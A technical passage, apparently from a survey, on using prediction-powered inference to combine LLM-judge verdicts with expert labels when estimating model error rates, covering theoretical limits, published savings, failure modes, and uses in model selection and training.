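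The formulas also matched simulation results closely, except in very small samples. Chen, Guo and Li warn that the formulas are noticeably off below 20 labels. With 20 labels, a pool of 500 and a predictor with 95% sensitivity and specificity, the formula overstated the power by about 10%. At the example's error rate, 20 labels would include only three or four wrong answers, too few to measure either the judge's errors or the margin reliably. When the data were strongly skewed, the formulas were also inaccurate in somewhat larger samples. In the simulations, a pool 10 to 20 times the size of the labelled sample already gave most of the benefit of a larger one.

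### The factor-of-two limit

*Limits to Scalable Evaluation at the Frontier* (Dorner, Nastl and Hardt, 2025) proves that ρ² is at most one half when the judge is no more accurate than the model under test. With such a judge, no unbiased correction can reduce the number of expert labels by more than half.

The theorem makes four assumptions:

- Expert labels and verdicts are both yes-or-no.
- The developer chooses the labelled answers uniformly at random.
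- The estimator uses only the labels and verdicts, not the text of the answers.
- The judge agrees with the experts on at least half of the answers, but no more often than the model is right.

In the last assumption, "accuracy" means how often the judge agrees with the experts about this model's answers. On questions with two possible answers, this equals the judge's own accuracy in answering them. On open-ended tasks, it may be much higher or lower than the judge's ability to do the task. A judge that approved every answer would be useless, yet it would agree with the experts exactly as often as the model is right. The theorem therefore covers judges that agree with the experts no more often than this one does.

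Dorner and colleagues first show that, under the first three assumptions, no unbiased estimator has a smaller variance than PPI with the best weight. The gain in effective sample size is therefore at most a factor of 1/(1 − ρ²). What remains is to show that ρ² cannot exceed one half. They do this with calculus, by finding the largest ρ² that the fourth assumption allows. A shorter argument leads to the same limit. With θ for the model's error rate, it has four steps:

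1. Divide the answers into flagged and passed, and let r be the share of wrong answers in each group. The part of the labels' variance that the verdicts cannot predict is the average of r(1 − r) over all answers. Dividing it by the total variance, θ(1 − θ), gives 1 − ρ².
2. The larger of r and 1 − r is at least one half, so r(1 − r) is at least half of the smaller one.
3. The average of the smaller one is the lowest disagreement with the experts that anyone could achieve by guessing labels from the verdicts. There are only four ways to guess: follow the judge, reverse its verdicts, pass everything or flag everything. Under the fourth assumption, none of them beats passing everything, which is wrong for a share θ of the answers.
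4. The average of r(1 − r) is therefore at least θ/2, and 1 − ρ² is at least 1/(2(1 − θ)). The gain is at most 2(1 − θ), or twice the model's accuracy.

The limit is slightly stricter than a factor of two. If the model is right 82% of the time, a judge that meets the assumptions can make each expert label worth at most 1.64 labels. If the model is right 60% of the time, the maximum is 1.2.

The gain can be close to a factor of two only if the model is very accurate. Suppose 10 of its 1,000 answers are wrong, and the judge flags those 10 and 10 correct ones. The judge then agrees with the experts on 99% of the answers, the model is also 99% accurate, and the gain is a factor of 1.98.

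The limit is much lower if the new model is better than the judge on every question. On questions with two possible answers, whenever such a model is wrong, the judge is wrong too and gives the same answer. The judge therefore marks all the model's mistakes as correct, and any answer it marks as wrong is actually right. Dorner and colleagues prove that the gain is then at most 12.5%.

The experiments used models from 2024 or earlier. On MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, three judges graded six models, and the best possible gain stayed below a factor of two except when strong judges graded the much weaker Llama 2 7B. GPT-4 also graded six chatbots on MT-Bench, a test in which experts had picked the better of two replies. The gain stayed below two there as well, though it came close for some chatbots. On TruthfulQA, which tests for common misconceptions, the gain was below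 two even when the strongest model graded the weakest.

Two refinements helped only a little. Having the judge, Llama 3.1 405B, report probabilities instead of choosing one option consistently increased the gain. The gain slightly exceeded two for Llama 3 70B, which was 5% less accurate than the judge, but not for models as capable as the judge or more so. The second refinement was to analyze the 57 MMLU subjects separately. No subject had a gain above two when GPT-4 judged Claude, and six did when Claude judged GPT-4.

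### Judges that do better than the model

The limit rises if the judge makes fewer mistakes than the model. Dorner and colleagues show that if the judge disagrees with the experts ε times as often as the model is wrong, the correction can make each expert label worth at most 2/ε labels. In principle, each label could be worth up to four if the judge makes half as many mistakes as the model, and up to 20 if it makes a tenth as many.

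These are upper limits, and the gain with a real judge can be much smaller. In the running example, the judge misjudges 9% of the answers and the model gets 18% wrong, so ε is one half. The gain is only a factor of 1.8, because the judge misses 39% of the wrong answers.

The theorem therefore most restricts developers of the newest models, who may have no stronger model to use as a judge. A company that deploys a small, cheap model can use the best available model as its judge.

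A judge can also outperform the model because its task is easier. If it has a reference answer, it only needs to compare two texts. Suppose that, with a reference answer, the judge in the running example caught 95% of the wrong answers and falsely flagged only 1% of the acceptable ones. Then ρ² would be 0.89, and the 200 expert labels would be worth about 1,500.

Without a reference, the judge may be better at checking an answer than at producing one. For example, finding the faulty step in a proof can be easier than writing the proof. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026) studies judges that are worse at solving the problems than the model they evaluate. In its experiments on code and logic, a second strong model criticises the proposed answer, and the weaker judge reads the whole exchange before deciding. The paper measures judges by a score that gives equal weight to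 correct and incorrect verdicts, because plain accuracy would reward a judge that always gave the same verdict. For the same reason, ρ² is more useful than plain accuracy to a developer planning a correction.

### What evaluations have measured

The first measured savings in language evaluation were small. *The price of debiasing automatic metrics in natural language evaluation* (Chaganty, Mussmann and Liang, 2018) combined human judgments with automatic metrics such as BLEU, which compares the wording of a text with a reference. On news summaries and answers to open questions, this cost only 7% to 13% less than human evaluation alone, which corresponds to a correlation of about 0.3 by the planning rule. The savings were small because the metrics tracked human judgments weakly. On the summaries, the paper's poster reports correlations between five metrics and the human measurements that ranged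 from almost zero to 0.41 in absolute value.

Chaganty and colleagues identified two limits on the saving, the metric and the question human evaluators are asked. Later researchers mostly worked on the metric, but the question matters as much. If 30% of the variance in the human labels is inconsistency that no one could predict from the text, even a perfect judge can save at most 70% of the labels. Clearer grading instructions can reduce that inconsistency, which increases the saving without any change to the judge.

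*AutoEval Done Right* (Boyeau, Angelopoulos and colleagues, 2024) compared power-tuned PPI with the trusted labels alone on three kinds of model. Power-tuned PPI raised the effective sample size by about 50% for estimating the accuracy of five image classifiers, with each classifier's own confidence as the prediction. The gain was similar for seven protein models on a data set of about 537,000 mutations, with another protein model as the predictor. Plain PPI did worse than the labels alone for the protein models.

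The third test is the closest to judging open-ended answers. It used 16,000 human votes on 20 chatbots from Chatbot Arena, revealing only a small random sample of them, while GPT-4o-mini judged every comparison. The effective sample size was 20% to 25% larger than with the human votes alone. Other judges gave gains of 20% to 35% with 200 human votes.

A newer judge does not guarantee that the correction will save labels. GPT-5.2 was one of the two judges in the Arena comparisons by Chen, Lu and colleagues, where no correction improved on the human votes alone. This is because J was low, between 0.14 and 0.46, and Dorner and colleagues prove that ρ² can't exceed J. If the voters and the judge both split their preferences about evenly between the two chatbots, ρ² would be close to J², which is between 2% and 21%.

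Gao, Sicilia and Shi (2026), in *Which Metrics Save the Most Human Annotation?*, studied comparisons between translation systems, using six data sets in which people had scored every translation. They revealed between 20 and 200 human scores and kept a pool of 800. Without correction, 95% intervals from the language-model judge GEMBA contained the true difference about 30% of the time. The corrected intervals contained it close to 95% of the time and were narrower than intervals from the human scores alone. MetricX, a metric designed for translation, narrowed them much more than BLEU did.

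When comparing two translation systems, the relevant ρ is the correlation between the difference in people's ratings of the two translations of each text and the difference in the judge's ratings. A judge that recognises difficult texts will have a high ordinary correlation with people's ratings, but the difficulty cancels when both systems translate the same text. Gao and colleagues therefore average the squared correlation of the differences over all pairs of systems and call the result the Prediction-Powered Saving Ratio. It ranks metrics quite differently from the usual measures of how well a metric ranks systems.

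They also found that testing both systems on the same texts saves labels, even without a judge. With human scores alone, using different texts raised the variance of the comparison by 16% to 181% on average, depending on the data set, so using the same texts would save 14% to 64% of the labels.

### PRECISE: a test in a working search engine

*PRECISE* (Divekar and Majumder, 2026), a paper by Amazon researchers, estimates the share of relevant products among the first few search results in a commercial service. The experts label individual products, but the target is an average over searches, so the method uses the judge's probability that each product is relevant to calculate the expected share of relevant results for each search. It then applies PPI++ to the searches.

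On a public data set of shopping searches, the researchers used 30 labelled searches, a pool of 60,000 and Claude 3 Sonnet as the judge. They report that the standard error fell from 4.45 to 3.50 points, equivalent to saving 38% of the labels. This result is uncertain because elsewhere the paper gives a standard error of 4.45 for the same judge and sample sizes, which would mean no saving. Chance may explain part of the discrepancy, since the researchers drew only 50 random samples of labelled searches.

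A pool much smaller than the full 60,000 searches seems to be enough. With 3,000 searches, the reported standard error was 3.67. Judging all 60,000 cost $946, so judging 3,000 would cost about $47.

The production test compared the existing search engine with two versions that used a language model to rewrite customers' queries, for example by translating Hindi words into English. Experts labelled results for 100 queries in two hours, and the judge graded another 8,400. In a later experiment with real customers, the first version increased daily sales by 4.1% and the second by 1.7%. *Statistically Reliable LLM-Based Ranking Evaluation via Prediction-Powered Inference* (Divekar, 2026) presents these results as confirming the ranking that the corrected estimates had predicted.

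The published figures don't show that the correction was needed. The researchers measured relevance for the first one, two and four results, under a strict and a loose definition, which gave six comparisons. In all six, the 100 expert-labelled queries alone ranked the first version above the second and the existing engine last. The corrected estimates also ranked the existing engine last in all six, but ranked the first version above the second in only three. The two versions differed by less than one percentage point, which is probably too small to detect with 100 labels. The test shows that a small expert sample was useful for this decision, but it doesn't show that the judge saved any labels.

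### Why the headline figures differ

Researchers express the same gain in several ways. In the running example, the judge makes the interval 25% narrower, saves 44% of the labels and raises the effective sample size by 79%. The next table converts the published gains over human labels alone into shares of labels saved:

| Evaluation | Source of the predictions | Reported gain | Labels saved |
|---|---|---|---|
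| Summaries and answers (Chaganty and colleagues) | Automatic metrics | 7% to 13% lower cost | 7% to 13% |
| Image classifiers (Boyeau and colleagues) | The classifiers' own confidence | 50% larger effective sample | 33% |
| Protein models (Boyeau and colleagues) | Another protein model | 50% larger effective sample | 33% |
| Chatbots (Boyeau and colleagues) | GPT-4o-mini | 20% to 25% larger effective sample | 17% to 20% |
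| Search results (Divekar and Majumder) | Claude 3 Sonnet | 21% smaller standard error | 38%, or none by the paper's other figure |

Dorner and colleagues reviewed earlier applications of PPI to model evaluation and found that the effective sample size rarely grew by more than 50% and never doubled. A developer without pilot data should therefore not count on saving more than about a third of the labels.

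The savings also depend on the baseline. In one survey, active inference saved over 80% of the labels compared with using human labels alone, but only about 25% compared with PPI. PPI can also be an easy baseline to beat, since it sometimes does worse than the labels alone, as it did with the protein models. Comparing a new method with both baselines is more informative. *Adaptive Prediction-Powered AutoEval with Reliability and Efficiency Guarantees* (2025) does this for a method that tests whether a model meets a requirement. It proves that, if the developer tolerates only a very small risk of a wrong approval, the method needs no more real data on average than either a test without a judge or an earlier judge-assisted test.

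A "label" can also mean different amounts of work. In *PRECISE*, one labelled search requires an expert to check four products, so the 30 labels represent 120 judgments.

Most published figures leave out the labels used to develop the judge. Suppose the developer in the running example had used 100 expert labels to improve the judge's prompt before drawing the random sample of 200. The estimate is as precise as one from 357 labels without a judge, but it takes 300 labels in total, so the saving is 16% instead of 44%. With 157 development labels, the saving would be zero. If the developer uses the same judge to evaluate ten models, each with its own 200 labels and a similar ρ², the 100 development labels add only 10 per model, and the saving is 41%.

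## When does the correction fail?

A corrected estimate can go wrong in three ways. Its interval can be valid but wider than the one from the expert labels alone, so that using the judge was a waste of money. Its interval can contain the target less often than the stated 95%. Or the estimate itself can be biased, in which case more labels of the same kind only narrow the interval around a wrong value. These are the usual causes:

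| Cause | What goes wrong | Do more labels help? |
|---|---|---|
| Too few labels | Wider interval, low coverage | Yes |
| Very rare failures | Low coverage | Yes, but it may take thousands |
| Labels on answers not chosen at random | Bias | No |
| Several answers from each conversation | Low coverage | No, the developer needs a different variance formula |
| A change in the judge or the traffic | Bias | Only new labels, or new verdicts on the old ones |
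| Tuning the judge on the correction labels | Bias, low coverage | Yes |

### Too few labels

With few labels, the developer has to estimate both the error rate and the judge's weight from very little data. For very large pools, Mani and colleagues worked out exactly when this makes PPI++ worse than the experts' average. If the labels and verdicts follow a bell curve (Gaussian data), PPI++ has the smaller variance only when their correlation exceeds 1/√(n − 2), where n is the number of labels. With 20 labels, this threshold is about 0.24. Cross-fitting estimates each weight from only half of the labels, which raises the threshold to 1/√(n/2 − 2), or about 0.35 with 20 labels. In a plain-language summary for ICML 2026, Mani and colleagues simplify the threshold to one divided by the square root of the sample size.

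With cross-fitting, a judge whose verdicts are unrelated to the labels multiplies the variance by 1 + 2/(n − 2), whatever the distribution of the data. This is a small increase, equivalent to discarding two labels.

The Gaussian rule is too optimistic for error rates, however. The last column of this table applies the exact cross-fitted variance from Mani and colleagues to the running example, where the correlation is 0.67:

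| Expert labels | Minimum correlation, Gaussian | Minimum with cross-fitting, Gaussian | Variance relative to experts alone, Gaussian with correlation 0.67 | The same for the example's yes-or-no verdicts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 0.24 | 0.35 | 71% | 109% |
| 50 | 0.14 | 0.21 | 61% | 76% |
| 200 | 0.07 | 0.10 | 57% | 60% |

With 20 labels, the example's judge is well above the Gaussian minimum but still makes the estimate worse. Each half of the sample has 10 labels and, on average, only 1.3 flagged answers, which is far too few to estimate how much weight to give a flag. The break-even point is about 24 labels.

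Mani and colleagues found a similar gap in tests on the protein data from the first PPI paper. The correlation was 0.81, so by the Gaussian rule PPI++ should start to help at 4 labels, or 8 with cross-fitting. In practice it needed about 10, or 20 with cross-fitting. They recommend that, before labelling, developers state a plausible range for each of three quantities: the share of answers the judge flags, the share of flags that are right and the share of passes that are right. Developers can then use the exact formula to find which method is best across those ranges. In their example, PPI++ was best throughout with 50 labels, but no single method was with 20.

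### Why the interval is too narrow

The simplest version of PPI++, which uses the same labels for λ and for the estimate, is slightly biased. For yes-or-no verdicts, with Var(F) taken from the pool, the formula from Mani and colleagues simplifies to

bias = −slope × (1 − 2 × share flagged)/n

where the slope is 0.77 in the example. The bias of about −0.3 points with 200 labels grows to −2.8 points with 20. It disappears if the judge flags exactly half of the answers.

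The more serious problem is that the interval can be too narrow. The usual variance formula treats λ as fixed, although the developer chose it to minimize the estimated variance in this sample. Mani and colleagues prove that the resulting variance estimate is never higher than the one for the experts' average, even when the true variance is higher. A developer who computes both intervals and reports the narrower one will therefore always choose PPI++. On the protein data, with 20 labels and a good predictor, the PPI++ intervals contained the target only 87% of the time, less often than the cross-fitted intervals or those from the labels alone.

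Cross-fitting solves both problems but makes the weight noisier. In the protein tests, the simple version usually had the smaller squared error despite its bias, so cross-fitting matters more for the interval than for the estimate.

### Making the weight more stable

Another remedy is to keep all the labels together but make λ less sensitive to chance. Eyre and Madras (2024), in *Regression for the Mean*, start from the fact that the best λ is a regression slope, and borrow a standard way of steadying slopes in small samples, called ridge regression. It adds a positive constant α to the denominator:

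λ = Cov(Y, F)/(Var(F) + α)

which the developer then divides by 1 + n/N as usual. With α = 0.05, the example's weight would fall from 0.75 to 0.52. Eyre and Madras choose α by cross-validation, meaning that they try several values and keep the one that best predicts labels left out of the fit. They also propose fitting an S-shaped curve, which suits a yes-or-no label better than a straight line.

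They tested both new methods on more than 50,000 answers from several language models, which people had labelled as refusals or not. Each trial revealed a small number of labels and used 1,000 other answers as the pool. For some models, PPI++ had an average error about 30% lower than the human labels alone. For others, its error was up to 20% higher, equivalent to losing almost a third of the labels. In that unfavourable case, both new methods still had an error about 10% lower than the labels alone.

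Eyre and Madras suspect that PPI++ fails when the judge gives nearly all answers the same verdict. Var(F) is then small, and dividing by it magnifies any error in the covariance. Their variance formula exaggerates this effect because it leaves out the covariance between two terms that share the same λ. But the exact formula from Mani and colleagues also divides by Var(F), so their explanation is still plausible.

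The improvement was largest at around 20 labels. With more labels, the ridge method becomes almost identical to PPI++. The S-shaped curve can do worse than the labels alone as the labelled sample approaches the size of the pool, unless the developer scales the curve down by a factor of 1 + n/N. The experiments measured the error of the estimates, not the coverage of intervals, so they do not show that either method fixes the 87% coverage.

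evalstats, a free Python package by Arawjo, addresses the interval directly. It resamples the labelled answers 800 times, recomputes λ each time, and records the share of resamples in which λ is at least one half. The final weight is

n/(n + 20) × tuned λ + 20/(n + 20) × that share

With 30 labels, a tuned λ of 0.75 and a share of 90%, the weight is 0.6 × 0.75 + 0.4 × 0.9 = 0.81. The package also adds the uncertainty in λ to the variance, which widens the interval.

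Arawjo checked this in simulations of nine significance tests, with 15, 30 or 80 labels and many kinds of biased judge. None of the 2,046 scenarios per test contained a real difference, so a test at the 5% level should have reported one 5% of the time. The corrected tests' average false positive rates were between 4.4% and 5.3%. The worst single scenarios reached 10% to 12.5%, not far above what chance would produce with 200 runs per scenario. Cross-fitting came slightly closer to 5% but gave wider intervals.

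evalstats refuses to report corrected results with fewer than 15 labels per condition, and Arawjo recommends at least 30. The floor of 15 is a judgment based loosely on the simulations, not a mathematical threshold. Arawjo also advises developers to aim for a squared correlation of at least 0.4 and to drop the judge if it is below 0.2, where the gain in the worst scenarios was only about 6% more effective labels.

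### Very rare failures

If a model fails on 0.1% of requests, for example by revealing private data, a random sample of 200 answers has an 82% chance of containing no failures.

Suppose also that the judge catches half of the failures and never raises a false alarm. In a pool of 10,000 answers, it flags about 5. About 90% of the time, the labelled sample will contain none of the failures the judge misses, so the judge and the experts will agree on every answer in it. The correction is then zero, and so is its estimated variance. The developer reports 0.05%, with an interval from 0.006% to 0.094%, which excludes the true rate of 0.1%. In the other 10% of samples, a single missed failure raises the estimate by half a percentage point. The estimates average 0.1%, but almost none are close to it.

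Ordinary proportions have the same problem. Arawjo simulated evaluations without a judge, including true rates as extreme as 2% and 98%. In the worst scenario, the standard 95% interval contained the true rate only 17% of the time, because a sample without failures gives an interval of zero width. The Wilson interval contained the true rate at least 91% of the time in every scenario. The Clopper-Pearson interval, which uses exact binomial probabilities instead of a bell curve, contained it at least 95% of the time and was about 10% wider than Wilson's on average.

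The developer can apply an exact method to the failures that the judge misses. Experts read all 5 flagged answers and 200 randomly chosen answers that the judge passed. If they find no failures among the 200, the *rule of three* gives an upper limit of about 3/200, or 1.5%, on the failure rate among passed answers, with 95% confidence. A higher rate would produce at least one failure in at least 95% of such samples. This limit is 15 times the true failure rate, but 200 labels cannot support a lower one. Lowering it to 0.1% would take about 3,000 labels with no failures. The judge does not reduce this number, because only expert labels on passed answers can show how many failures it misses.

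Planting known failures takes less work. If the developer inserts 100 artificial failures and the judge catches 50, its sensitivity is about 50%. Five confirmed flags then suggest about 10 failures in the pool. An exact interval for a count of 5 runs from 1.6 to 11.7, so the failure rate is between 0.03% and 0.23%, before allowing for uncertainty in the sensitivity. This is much tighter than 1.5%, but it assumes that the judge catches natural failures as often as artificial ones.

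The margin of error can also be misleadingly small when the model agrees with the experts on every label in a small sample. For such cases, Arawjo suggests adding two imaginary answers to the labelled sample, one miss and one false alarm, and disclosing them. With 30 labels and no disagreements, this gives a margin of about 9 points instead of almost zero. evalstats does not do this automatically.

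### A judge that flags nothing

Zhang, Wang and Lei (2026), in *Catching One in Five*, studied an agent that takes orders for a coffee brand in Singapore. In one batch of 100 test conversations, an automated check passed all 100, but a human reviewer who read all the transcripts confirmed 23 distinct defects, such as unrequested items in the cart.

The Rogan-Gladen formula cannot correct the estimate when the judge flags nothing. Its numerator is then the specificity minus 1, so the estimated defect rate is zero or negative whatever the sensitivity. PPI instead gives the experts' average, so the developer saves no labels but is not misled.

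The language model may have detected problems despite the zero. In a larger set of 220 conversations, the judge model noted a suspected bug in 125. Of these notes, 114 described problems with order confirmation or the cart. The scoring sheet had no category for such problems, so the judge filed 113 of them under "brand voice". The automated check did not use the scores. It failed a conversation only if the agent crashed, did not reply or broke a fixed rule.

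A developer in this position should use the judge's notes as F instead of the check's result. Zhang and colleagues did not measure how often the notes were wrong, so the size of the gain is unknown. Their test conversations also over-represented difficult situations, so the check would probably have missed a smaller share of the defects in ordinary traffic.

### Labels on the wrong answers

Developers easily break the rule that labelling must be random. They may send the experts more of the flagged answers because those look more interesting, or use answers that customers complained about. The next table shows the average result of each mistake in the running example, if the developer analyses the labels as though they came from a random sample:

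| How answers reach the experts | Experts' average | PPI | Chain rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| At random | 18.0% | 17.0% | 17.2% |
| Half flagged, half passed | 46.3% | 8.3% | 17.2% |
| Wrong answers twice as likely as acceptable ones | 30.5% | 22.2% | 24.1% |

In the second row, the experts read 100 flagged answers, about 85 of them wrong, and 100 passed answers, about 8 of them wrong. The judge flagged 50% of this sample and the experts called 46.3% wrong, so the judge seems too strict by 3.7 points. PPI subtracts this from 12% and gives 8.3%, less than half the correct figure. With its default settings, ppi_py would give the same answer, because the tuned weight would be above 1 and the package would cap it at 1.

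The chain rule formula gives the correct error rate because it uses only the share of wrong answers *within* each verdict, which this kind of selection does not change. The developer could also weight each correction by its known labelling probability. Both remedies require knowing what determined the selection.

In the third row, nobody knows that. Customers complain about wrong answers more often than about acceptable ones with the same verdict, so the share of wrong answers is too high among both flagged and passed answers. Using the judge's verdicts removes part of the bias, but no formula based on them can remove all of it.

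Arawjo also simulated statistical tests under non-random labelling. They held up well on average, with false-positive rates of 4.7% to 6.3%. But in the worst scenario, the Friedman test, which compares rankings of the same items under several conditions, reported a nonexistent difference 59% of the time. The paired t-test and two similar tests had lower worst-case rates of 18% to 22%. The averages are more reassuring than they would be for a single error rate, because a bias that affects two systems equally cancels out when a test compares them.

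An easy warning sign to check is a difference between the judge's average on the labelled sample and its average on the pool. In the example, the judge flagged 13% of the labelled sample and 12% of the pool, a difference of less than half a standard error. If half the labelled answers had been flagged and half passed, the difference would have been more than 10 standard errors. But a small difference does not prove that the labelling was random, since experts may avoid answers that are hard in ways that don't affect the judge's verdicts.

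### Labels that never come back

A random sample stops being random if some of the labels are missing. Suppose the developer sends out 200 answers, and the experts label 180 and call 30 of them wrong. The error rate in the sample is 15% if all 20 unlabeled answers are acceptable and 25% if all 20 are wrong. That 10-point range is wider than the PPI++ interval of plus or minus 4 points.

The judge's verdicts on the 20 missing answers help narrow the range. If the judge flagged them about as often as the others, the experts may have skipped them for unrelated reasons, such as running out of time. If it flagged half of them, the experts probably avoided bad or confusing answers. Weighting the returned labels by verdict corrects for that avoidance only if, among answers with the same verdict, the missing ones are no worse than the labeled ones. Asking another expert to label the missing 20 is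 safer than any adjustment. Replacing them with 20 new answers restores the sample size but not the random selection, because the experts may skip the hard ones again.

### Several answers from one conversation

The variance formulas assume that the labelled answers are independent. Answers from the same conversation usually are not, because a misunderstanding in the first reply can make all the later ones wrong, and the judge may miss it each time.

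Suppose the 200 labelled answers come from 40 randomly chosen conversations with 5 answers each. The estimate is still unbiased, but the variance is larger by a factor that survey statisticians also call a design effect:

1 + (answers per conversation − 1) × correlation within conversations

If the judge's errors have a correlation of 0.3 within a conversation, the factor is 1 + 4 × 0.3 = 2.2. The 200 labels then carry about as much information as 91 independent ones. The margin should be 5.9 points instead of 4.0. An interval that ignores the clustering would contain the target about 81% of the time instead of 95%.

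The design effect depends on how correlated the corrections, Y − λF, are within a conversation, not on how correlated the labels are. If some conversations are harder than others and the judge's verdicts reflect this, subtracting λF removes part of the similarity between labels from the same conversation, and the design effect is smaller than for the experts' average.

The developer can fix this by treating each conversation as the unit, as *PRECISE* does with searches. The developer computes the average correction in each of the 40 conversations, then calculates the standard error from the spread of those 40 averages. If the developer can choose which answers the expert labels, labelling one answer from each of 200 conversations is better, unless reading the earlier turns takes up most of the expert's time.

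### When the judge or the traffic changes

A correction can also go out of date. Suppose a provider updates the judge, and the new version is more lenient, flagging 9% of the pool instead of 12%. If the developer still adds the old correction of 5 points, the estimate falls from 17% to 14%, and the model seems to have improved.

The developer can fix this without new expert labels by running the new judge on the same 200 labelled answers. If the judge flags 10% of them, the new correction is 18% − 10% = 8 points, and the estimate returns to 17%. At the two cents per verdict assumed earlier, the 200 verdicts cost $4.

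The difficulty is noticing the change in the first place. Li (2026), in *Who Drifted*, designed a method for products under continuous monitoring, where a falling quality score may mean either a worse product or a stricter judge. It works as follows:

1. Before monitoring starts, set aside about 200 items with human labels. Li calls these anchors.
2. After every five new items, have the current judge score one randomly chosen anchor again.
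3. Compare the gap between its score and the human label with the average gap at the start. Multiply the evidence from each comparison into a running e-value, which allows checking after every item, and raise an alarm when it passes a fixed limit.
4. Run a similar monitor on the product's own scores.
5. If the anchor alarm comes first, or within 300 items after the product alarm, blame the judge. Otherwise blame the product.

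The anchors and their labels never change, so a worse product cannot affect them. Li tested the method on two data sets, one of assistant replies and one of summaries, with 60 simulated streams per condition. Replacing the judge, Gemini 3.1 Pro, with Gemini 3.5 Flash raised most scores slightly, and the method detected the change in all 60 streams of replies and 50 of 60 streams of summaries. A stricter scoring prompt was a harder test because it made the product look worse, which could set off the product alarm. The method correctly attributed the change to the judge in 110 of 120 streams of replies and all 120 streams of summaries.

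A common alternative is to rerun an ordinary significance test on the most recent scores after each new observation. On the replies, this raised a false alarm in 75% of the streams where nothing had changed, compared with 3% for the anchor method.

The method needs enough anchors. With 50 anchors and one check every 20 items, it detected the change of model in only 7% of the streams. Even with 200 anchors, it typically detected the change on the replies about 500 items after it happened. When the product and the judge change at the same time, the rule by design attributes the change to the judge, so the developer should check the product again after fixing the judge.

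Anchors also cannot reveal a change in the traffic, because an unchanged judge still gives them the same scores. Suppose 30% of requests now involve long documents, where the judge misses errors in 20% of answers instead of 7%. Its average bias goes from −5 to about −9 points, so the old correction leaves the estimate about 4 points too low.

Detecting a shift in the judge's bias requires fresh expert labels from current traffic. With 50 new labels, a shift of less than about 9 points would usually go unnoticed. If the developer knows which kinds of request have become more common, labeling those separately is more efficient. If only the model's error rate has changed, the Rogan-Gladen correction may still work with old labels.

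### Tuning the judge on the correction labels

Choosing the judge's prompt on the correction labels makes the correction too small. A simple example shows how large the effect can be.

Suppose a developer tries 20 prompts on the 200 labelled answers and keeps the one that agrees best with the experts. For simplicity, suppose each prompt has misses on 7% of answers and false alarms on 2%, and that errors are independent across prompts. By chance, the chosen prompt will disagree with the experts on only about 5.2% of the labelled answers, although its true rate is 9%. Its apparent bias will be about −2.9 points instead of −5, so the corrected estimate will be about 2 points too low on average, and its reported margin will be 3.2 points instead of 4.1. Real prompts for the same model share many of their errors, so both effects would usually be smaller, but they grow with the number of prompts.

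The developer can avoid this by choosing the prompt on 100 of the labels and computing the correction from the other 100. The margin for plain PPI then rises to 5.8 points. Cross-fitting recovers most of the lost precision. The developer chooses one prompt on each half, corrects its estimate with the other half and averages the two estimates. If the prompts differ, the pool has to be judged twice. When there are several rounds of evaluation, it is simpler to use the labels from each finished round to tune the judge for the next.

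## Can corrected judgments be used to select and train models?

Developers also use error rates to choose between models and judges' verdicts to train new ones. In both cases they look for whatever scores best, and the best score is often partly due to error.

### Why the best of many scores is too good

Suppose a developer has ten candidate models, each with a true error rate of 18%. For each one they collect 200 expert labels and compute a PPI++ estimate with a standard error of about 2 points, as in the running example. Each estimate is practically unbiased, but the lowest of the ten will average 14.9%. If the developer picks that model and reports its estimate, the figure will be about 3 points too low. The problem grows with the number of candidates:

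| Candidates | Average shortfall of the lowest estimate | Coverage of its 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1.2 points | 95% |
| 10 | 3.1 points | 78% |
| 25 | 4.0 points | 53% |
| 100 | 5.1 points | 8% |

The table assumes equally good candidates with independent errors. The shortfall is smaller if one model is clearly better than the rest, or if all the models answer the same prompts, because a lucky draw of easy prompts then helps them all. Models that the judge grades unreliably have an unfair advantage because their noisier estimates are more likely to be the lowest by chance.

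The simplest remedy is to draw 200 new labels for the winner and report only the estimate from those. This adds 10% to the 2,000 labels already collected. The developer can also compute 99.5% intervals for all ten models instead, which together contain all ten true rates at least 95% of the time. This widens the margin from 4.0 to 5.7 points. Choosing by the judge's raw verdicts would reduce the noise, but it would favour models whose mistakes the judge misses.

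### Approving a model with a guarantee

In *Adaptive Prediction-Powered AutoEval with Reliability and Efficiency Guarantees*, Park, Zecchin and Simeone test whether a model's error rate is below a limit. Their method, R-AutoEval+, treats the test as a series of bets that it is. Suppose the limit is 25%, and the developer starts with an imaginary wealth of 1 and stakes part of it on each labelled answer. For example, one possible stake multiplies the wealth by 1.125 for each acceptable answer and by 0.625 for each wrong one. If the true error rate is 25%, these factors average 1, so the wealth doesn't grow on average. If it is 18%, they average 1.035.

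The wealth is an e-value, so if a model is over the limit, the wealth has at most a 10% chance of ever reaching 10, however often the developer checks. The developer therefore approves the model once the wealth reaches 10.

To make the bets less noisy, the method replaces each expert label with a PPI++ estimate computed from the labeled answer and a batch of pool answers. The best weight on the judge is unknown, so the method divides the starting wealth among ten accounts with weights from 0 to 1. The total is at least a tenth of what the best account would have held if it had received all the starting wealth. That loss matters little when a test is very strict, because the required wealth is then very large. This is why the method is guaranteed to need no more labels than other tests only when the test is very strict.

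With several candidates, the developer must also allow for the number of tests. If 25 models were all over the limit, independent tests with a 10% error rate could approve at least one of them up to 93% of the time. Park and colleagues use two standard solutions:

- Require a wealth of 250 instead of 10 for each of the 25 models.
- Fix an order in advance, such as from the least to the most compressed model, and stop at the first model that fails. To approve any bad model, the developer must first approve the earliest bad one in the list, which happens at most 10% of the time.

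One experiment tested ways to choose the smallest compressed version of Llama 3.1 8B that lost at most 10% of its performance on trivia questions. With 150 labelled questions, choosing by raw averages from either the labels or the judge sometimes led to larger losses, while R-AutoEval+ stayed within the limit. It found smaller models than a test using the labels alone when the judge was accurate, and did about as well as that test when the judge was poor. Its guarantee covers only whether the chosen model meets the limit, so the developer still needs fresh labels to report that model's error rate.

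### Correcting a training loss

Training adjusts a model's parameters, the numbers that determine its outputs, to reduce a loss. Suppose the developer wants to train a small model to predict whether experts would call an answer wrong. With w for the parameters, the corrected loss is

corrected loss(w) = average loss against the judge's labels on the pool + (average loss against the expert labels − average loss against the judge's labels, both on the labelled sample)

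This is the PPI estimate with losses in place of verdicts, so the same proof shows that it is unbiased for fixed w. Training uses the gradient, the slope of the loss with respect to each parameter. The gradient of an average is the average of the gradients, so the corrected gradient is also unbiased. As with an error rate, the loss estimate is unbiased for any fixed weight λ on the judge terms.

An early version came from *Doubly Robust Self-Training* (Zhu, Ding and colleagues, 2023). The usual practice was to mix trusted and machine-made labels and treat them alike. With 200 expert labels and 10,000 verdicts, the experts supply only 2% of the mixture. If the model being trained is just a single error rate, training on the mixture gives (1,200 + 36)/10,200, or 12.1%, close to the judge's 12%. The corrected loss gives 17.0%.

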